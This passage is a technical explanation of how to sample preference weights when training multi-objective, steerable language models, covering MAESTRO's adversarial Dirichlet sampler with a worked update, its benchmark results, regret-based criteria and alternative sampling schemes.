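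The contrast also doesn't account for the distance between the two weight vectors. With two objectives and uniform draws, they are within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time. In the hunting example without a KL penalty, the list with legal advice is the best response at every helpfulness weight from 0.36 to 0.75. If the model writes it for a weight of 0.4 and the program draws 0.7 as the contrast, training makes the list less likely at 0.7, where it is also the best response. On this prompt, two uniformly drawn weights have the same best response about 34% of the time. The preference loss can reverse the effect when 0.7 is next drawn as the weight for generation, but the two losses conflict wherever behaviour should stay the same across weights. Scaling the contrast by the distance between the weights would reduce the conflict for weights that are close together, though not for a pair like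 0.4 and 0.7.

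## Can training find the weights that need more practice?

To choose a fixed sampling rule, developers must guess before training which weights will be hard. This is difficult because the best concentration differed between pairs of objectives, and the hard weights may change as the model improves. Adaptive sampling instead measures how the model performs at different weights during training and adjusts the sampling distribution in response. The most developed version for language models is MAESTRO, the adaptive method that Lee and colleagues compared with fixed concentrations.

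### How MAESTRO works

Let $R_\theta(w)$ be the list of average rewards that the model earns when it runs at weights $w$. MAESTRO's objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha\in[\alpha_{\min},\,\alpha_{\max}]^k}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w\cdot R_\theta(w)\big]$$

The inner minimum selects the Dirichlet distribution under which the model does worst, and the model then trains on draws from it. Training on an ordinary average can leave the model doing poorly in a rarely sampled region of weights, as Lee and colleagues' lemma showed. Here, doing poorly in a region would lead to more draws from it. The paper calls the sampling side an adversary because its updates lower the model's score.

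All concentrations start at 1, which gives uniform sampling. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Take eight prompts, draw a weight vector for each from the current Dirichlet distribution, generate the responses and score them with every reward model.
2. Estimate how the average payoff would change if each concentration rose slightly, and move the concentrations in the direction that lowers it.
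3. Draw weight vectors for 64 prompts from the new distribution, and update the model on the ordinary scalarised reward with PPO.

The second step needs the gradient of an average over random draws, and $\alpha$ affects that average only by changing which draws come up. The score-function method handles this by multiplying each payoff by the rate at which a larger $\alpha_i$ would make that draw more likely. For a Dirichlet distribution, with $S$ the sum of the concentrations and $B$ the number of draws, the estimate is

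$$\hat g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(P_j-b)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\psi(\alpha_i)+\psi(S)\big)$$

Here $P_j$ is the payoff of draw $j$, $b$ is the batch's average payoff, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The last bracket is simply how far $\log w_{j,i}$ lies above its own average. If draws with a large weight on objective $i$ tend to have low payoffs, $\hat g_i$ is negative and $\alpha_i$ should rise. The update is

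$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\hat g_i},\;\alpha_{\min},\,\alpha_{\max}\big)$$

with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every concentration positive, whereas subtracting a step could make one negative.

The payoff isn't the raw scalarised reward, because a reward with a large numerical range would then dominate the update. MAESTRO compares each response with the others in the batch, one objective at a time:

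$$\tilde r_{j,i}=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{l\neq j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_{j,i}-r_{l,i})\big),\qquad P_j=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,\tilde r_{j,i}$$

With a very large $\tau$, this is the share of the other responses that response $j$ beats. Lee and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, which keeps some information about the size of the gaps.

### One update by hand

Take two objectives, concentrations of (1, 1) and an invented batch of four responses instead of eight.

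| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness scores | Payoff on each | Weighted payoff | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 and 2 | 0.15 and 0.90 | 0.83 | +0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.37 and 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.23 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.63 and 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 2 and −1 | 0.85 and 0.20 | 0.79 | +0.14 |

The first response scores 2, 2 and 3 points higher on harmlessness than the others. Applying $\sigma$ gives 0.88, 0.88 and 0.95, which average 0.90. Harmlessness has 90% of the weight, so the weighted payoff is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.83.

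At concentrations of (1, 1), $\psi(2)-\psi(1)$ is exactly 1, so the last bracket in the gradient is $\log w+1$. For the helpfulness weight, its four values are −1.30, 0.08, 0.49 and 0.89. For the harmlessness weight, they are the same values in reverse order. The gradients are

$$\hat g_{\text{help}}=\tfrac14\big[0.18(-1.30)-0.23(0.08)-0.09(0.49)+0.14(0.89)\big]\approx-0.043$$

$$\hat g_{\text{harm}}=\tfrac14\big[0.18(0.89)-0.23(0.49)-0.09(0.08)+0.14(-1.30)\big]\approx-0.035$$

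The new concentrations are $e^{0.0043}=1.0043$ for helpfulness and $e^{0.0035}=1.0035$ for harmlessness. Both rise because the two mid-range weights had the lowest payoffs, so the next draws will cluster very slightly more in the middle.

In real training, each update is mostly noise. If payoffs vary by about 0.2 between responses, a batch of eight gives each gradient an error of about 0.07, which is larger than either gradient here. These errors largely cancel over hundreds of updates.

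### What moves the concentrations

The payoffs on each objective always average 0.5 within a batch, because $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$. A model that ignores the preference weights therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5 everywhere on the simplex, and the concentrations drift only through noise. Once the model learns to follow the weights, responses generated with a 90% weight on helpfulness rank high on helpfulness, which counts most toward their payoff. Payoffs near the corners of the simplex then rise above those in the middle, and the concentrations start to grow.

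For a rough estimate, suppose the payoff on each objective equals its weight, so the weighted payoff at helpfulness weight $t$ is $t^2+(1-t)^2$. BeaverTails has 30,000 training prompts, or about 470 batches of 64. Over that many updates, both concentrations would rise from 1 to about 3. Over the roughly 2,500 batches in HH-RLHF, they would reach about 7.

On humour and helpfulness, a fixed concentration of 5 collapsed the front, yet MAESTRO, whose payoffs also tend to push draws towards the middle, did better than all three fixed settings. This might be because MAESTRO starts with uniform draws, which include plenty near the corners, and concentrates on the middle only after the model has begun to respond to its weights. A plot of the concentrations over training would show whether this happened.

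When a model barely responds to the preference weights, its payoff is flat across them, so the sampler has nothing to correct. Lee and colleagues note that the sampler also has little to find when the objectives hardly conflict, because the worst case is then nearly the same at every weight. A developer couldn't tell from the payoffs alone whether there was no trade-off to learn or the model had failed to learn one.

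### Why the adversary is a distribution

The objective could have used the single worst weight vector instead. An unrestricted sampler would put all its probability there, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Training would then reward improvement only at that point, and the target would change abruptly whenever another point became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with bounded concentrations spreads training over nearby weight vectors.

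Lee and colleagues bound the price of this spreading. Suppose the scalarised return changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, adding up the changes in all of them. The lowest average that the bounded Dirichlet family can reach is then above the true worst-case return by at most

$$L\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\alpha_{\max}+1}}+\frac{2k\,\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}}\right)$$

MAESTRO limits the concentrations to between 0.001 and 100, which gives about $0.14L$ for two objectives. Nearly all of this comes from the upper limit, which would have to rise to about 400 to halve the figure. In the rough calculation above, the concentrations never get near 100, so the length of the run and the step size may restrict the sampler more than the upper limit does.

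The lower limit instead keeps the gradient estimate stable. The variance of the bracket in the estimate grows roughly as $1/\alpha_i^2$ as a concentration $\alpha_i$ approaches zero, so without the limit a few draws could make the estimate completely wrong.

The bound applies to the stated objective, which the algorithm only approximates. Lee and colleagues call their update a heuristic because the payoff depends on the rest of the batch and isn't the reward that the policy maximises. They also found that the details of the payoff hardly matter. The fronts were similar when they rescaled each reward by its minimum and maximum, and when they varied $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5.

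### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

The table gives each method's return at the worst-served of eleven test weights, averaged over Lee and colleagues' five seeds.

| Method | BeaverTails, harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails, humour and helpfulness | TL;DR, summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
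| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lead is far larger than its standard deviation across seeds, which is about 0.03 on both pairs. MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume there (10.6 against 9.5 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness) and the highest average scalarised return.

On summarisation, MAESTRO came fourth of five on worst-case return, the measure closest to its own objective. It came third on average scalarised return, with 0.604 against 0.670 for Panacea and 0.645 for Bone Soups. Its hypervolume was nominally the highest, at 1.478 against 1.470, but this is a tie given the standard deviation of 0.111.

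MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails can't all be credited to the adversary, because the other methods also differ from it in architecture or training. The comparison with fixed Dirichlet distributions isolates the effect of sampling much better, because only the concentrations change. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed settings on both pairs of objectives. It had better scores along the whole front for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the gap was much larger for humour and helpfulness. Measuring how much of the 0.760 comes from adaptation would require running the same model on BeaverTails with the concentrations held at 1, again with five seeds.

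MAESTRO took the least compute to train of the methods compared, at 8.95 GPU hours on BeaverTails, against 18.5 for Rewarded Soups and 20.4 for Panacea. Eleven specialists took 102 GPU hours, or 9.3 each, so MAESTRO took about as much compute as one specialist. It needs less compute because it trains a single model in one pass through the data. The adversary adds eight generated responses to every 64, so a developer who already trains a conditioned policy could add it with little extra compute.

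### Low return without too little practice

MAESTRO directs practice to weights with low payoffs, but a low payoff doesn't always mean poor training, since the highest achievable payoff is lower for some weights. On BeaverTails, even a perfect model would tend to score lowest near the centre of the simplex, so the low returns there don't necessarily show that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts, as Lee and colleagues suggest they do.

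In the hunting example, the refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, the list with legal advice scores 8 and 5, and the list without the advice scores 9 and 2. We ignore the KL penalty and suppose that a model has learned to switch from the refusal to the list with advice at the right weight but has never learned to leave the advice out.

| Weight on helpfulness | Best achievable return | Model's return | Regret |
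|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Regret is the best achievable return minus the model's return. A sampler that favors weights with low returns would draw more often near 0.36, where the model already achieves the best return, and less often near 1, where it can still improve. Comparing each response with the batch average, as MAESTRO does, doesn't fix this. If the weights are sampled uniformly, the list with advice at a weight of 1 beats the average response by 2.5 points, while the advantage at 0.36 is almost zero.

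The draws at 0.36 have some use because 0.36 is a switching point, and extra practice there helps the model place the switch accurately. In this example, the best achievable return is lowest at a switching point, which may partly explain why favoring weights with low returns works as well as it does. But the sampler would neglect another switching point at 0.75.

A regret criterion would instead choose parameters to solve

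$$\min_\theta\;\max_w\;\big[V^*(w)-J_w(\theta)\big]$$

where $V^*(w)$ is the best value that any parameters could reach at $w$. An optimal policy has zero regret at every weight, which is why *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scores its game-playing agents by regret instead of return.

The same choice arises when a model must handle several data distributions. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The model must use a single estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and is scored by squared error. The estimate 0.3 has an average error of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the coin, while 0.6 has 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst error selects 0.6, because both estimates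 do worst on the coin. But 0.25 of the coin's error is due to chance, and no estimate can remove it. Measured against the better estimate for each distribution, 0.3 is never more than 0.03 worse, while 0.6 can be 0.21 worse. A weighting with a low attainable maximum has the same effect as the coin.

Selecting by regret can also give a bad result, as an example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Candidate A has a loss of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another, while candidate B has a loss of just over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Most people would pick B. But a third candidate has no loss on the first distribution, so A and B both have a regret of about 0.5 there, and A is selected because its regret is very slightly lower. For a conditioned policy, one corner with a very high attainable score could dominate training in the same way, even if its users were already well served.

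How much the two criteria differ depends on the problem. Nietert and Kuhn (2026) prove in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* that, for linear regression, worst-case training can have much higher regret than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Worst-case training does achieve the best possible rate when the shift between training and test data is very small.

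In practice, $V^*(w)$ is unknown. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) notes that Agarwal and Zhang's method needs a separate fit for every distribution. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimate each distribution's minimum loss during training and prove that they can control the resulting bias. A language model would need the equivalent of a specialist at each weight. Based on Lee and colleagues' training times, training eleven specialists plus MAESTRO would take about 12 times as long as training MAESTRO alone.

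Training can find some of the regret without specialists. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) build up a set of separate policies for agents outside language modelling. They use a theorem that the largest shortfall of such a set always occurs at a corner of the simplex or at a weight where the best stored policy changes. (They call these "corner weights", a wider meaning than "corner" has here.) If the set contained only the refusal and the list without advice, the two would tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.47, with a score of 5.3. The list with advice would score 6.4 there, and the shortfall would be largest at that weight. The method chooses among the candidate weights by combining the stored policies action by action and training where the combination guarantees the largest improvement.

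A conditioned language model has no set of stored policies, but a developer can still use part of the idea. The developer generates responses at several settings and scores all of them under each weight vector. If responses requested at another setting score higher under $w$ than those requested at $w$, the model's regret at $w$ is at least the difference. In the earlier invented sweep of five settings, the return at a helpfulness weight of 0.75 was 5.75, but the responses from the setting at 1 would have scored 7.25 there, so the regret was at least 1.5. This test needs no extra training, but it can't detect a response that the model never produces, such as the missing list without advice.

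### Several weak regions at once

A single Dirichlet distribution can have only one peak inside the simplex. With two objectives, it can favour one interior region, one end or both ends, but not two separate interior regions. Suppose a model is weak at helpfulness weights of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8. Uniform sampling puts 20% of draws in those two bands, and the best choice of equal concentrations raises this only to about 22%. Unequal concentrations can favour one band but undersample the other. An equal mixture of two Dirichlet distributions, with concentrations (20, 60) and (60, 20), would put about 70% of draws in the two bands.

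*Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such mixtures for optimisation test problems and image classifiers. After each pass, the method keeps the network's best and most widely spaced solutions and refits the mixture to them. On a problem whose Pareto front has four separate pieces, a mixture with one component concentrated on one area, while a mixture with four components roughly matched all four pieces.

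This method shifts sampling in the opposite direction from MAESTRO, towards weights that already give good solutions, because some weights in these problems point at gaps in the front, where there is nothing to learn. A language model's scalarised reward has no such gaps, because every weight vector has a best response, although many weights may share it. Favouring weights that already do well can also be self-reinforcing. On one image dataset, the good solutions clustered in the middle of the front, so the sampler drew more weights there, and most of the final solutions ended up there too. The method still had the highest hypervolume on that dataset.

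*Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* also favors weights that gave good results, but it creates new weight vectors from them instead of fitting a distribution. It starts with uniform draws, keeps the small share of weight vectors with the best results, combines pairs of them, adds random mutations and rescales the new vectors to sum to 1. The experiments added this method to five algorithms and tested each on seven problems, with 11 runs per combination. The average result improved in 33 of the 35 combinations, with the clearest gains on problems whose Pareto fronts were broken into pieces or had collapsed into a lower dimension.

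Both exceptions occurred on the one problem with a smooth, outward-curving front, where uniform sampling already works well. One involved the algorithm that uses a plain weighted sum, the closest match to how language models combine rewards. That algorithm improved on the other six problems, so the method may still help language models, but it will probably help less when the front is smooth.

### A schedule that follows benchmark scores

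*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned weight schedule to language models. It extends DPO to rank several responses at once on four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and fluency. The schedule favours weights that should lead to high accuracy on six standard benchmarks. With Llama 3.2-1B Instruct, average accuracy was 46.82% with the schedule and 46.23% with fixed equal weights.

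The evidence that the schedule learned anything is weak. Sun and colleagues trained at the four corners and at equal weights, then fitted a polynomial with 15 coefficients to those five results. Its predictions for ten random weight vectors ranged only from 45.9% to 46.2%. The resulting probabilities of choosing each vector ranged from 8% to 11%, so the choice was nearly uniform. Most of the improvement came from one benchmark of school science questions.

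The gain may simply come from giving instruction-following more weight on average. In the loss as the paper writes it, the model doesn't receive the weights and the loss is linear in them, so training on varied weights is equivalent, on average, to training at their mean. For the ten listed candidates, that mean gives instruction-following 32% of the weight instead of 25%, and of the four corner models, the one trained on instruction-following scored best on the science questions. A run with weights fixed at that mean would test this explanation. Either way, the experiment measures general accuracy and not steerability, so it provides little evidence about which weights a conditioned policy should practise.

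### Weights suited to the prompt

All these methods treat a weight vector as equally reasonable for every prompt. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that random weights often don't suit the prompt, so training on them wastes computation. They instead use a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. To train it, they take responses that people preferred, score them with every reward model and convert the scores into weights that sum to 1, giving more weight to objectives with higher scores.

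They tested this against Rewards-in-Context, which samples preferences at random in its online phase. With equal weights at test time on the dialogue task, the prompt-specific version raised harmlessness from 0.34 to 0.57 and helpfulness from 2.00 to 2.10. With humour as a third objective, harmlessness and humour rose while helpfulness fell from 1.31 to 1.28. The two methods also use different information in the prompt (weights in one, reward scores in the other), so the change in sampling may not explain the whole difference.

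The way they infer weights is also questionable, because a response can score high on an objective that people didn't care about. For example, almost any answer about the health benefits of yogurt is harmless, so harmlessness is hardly at stake. But if the preferred answer scored 3 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, the formula at its standard temperature would put 73% of the weight on harmlessness.

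Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of prompt-specific weights, but it compares them with one fixed weight vector, not with random sampling. The theorem gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the optimum. The bound for their method shrinks to zero as data accumulates, but this doesn't show that the shortfall itself disappears.

Lee and colleagues reply that a single predicted weight vector per prompt does not cover any region of the simplex. A user may ask for 90% humour on a question about tax, and a steerable model's training should include weights close to that even if most people would choose differently. The objection is therefore strongest for a product that sets the weights itself, and much weaker for one that lets users set them with a slider. Liu and colleagues' model responded to requested weights in a sweep, probably partly because the weights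 in its first training phase varied from one response to the next.

A developer who wants both could take half the draws from the predictor and half from the whole simplex. With two objectives, a run of 30,000 draws would include about 3,000 uniform draws near the corners. With five, it would include only seven or eight, so the uniform half would need extra corner draws.
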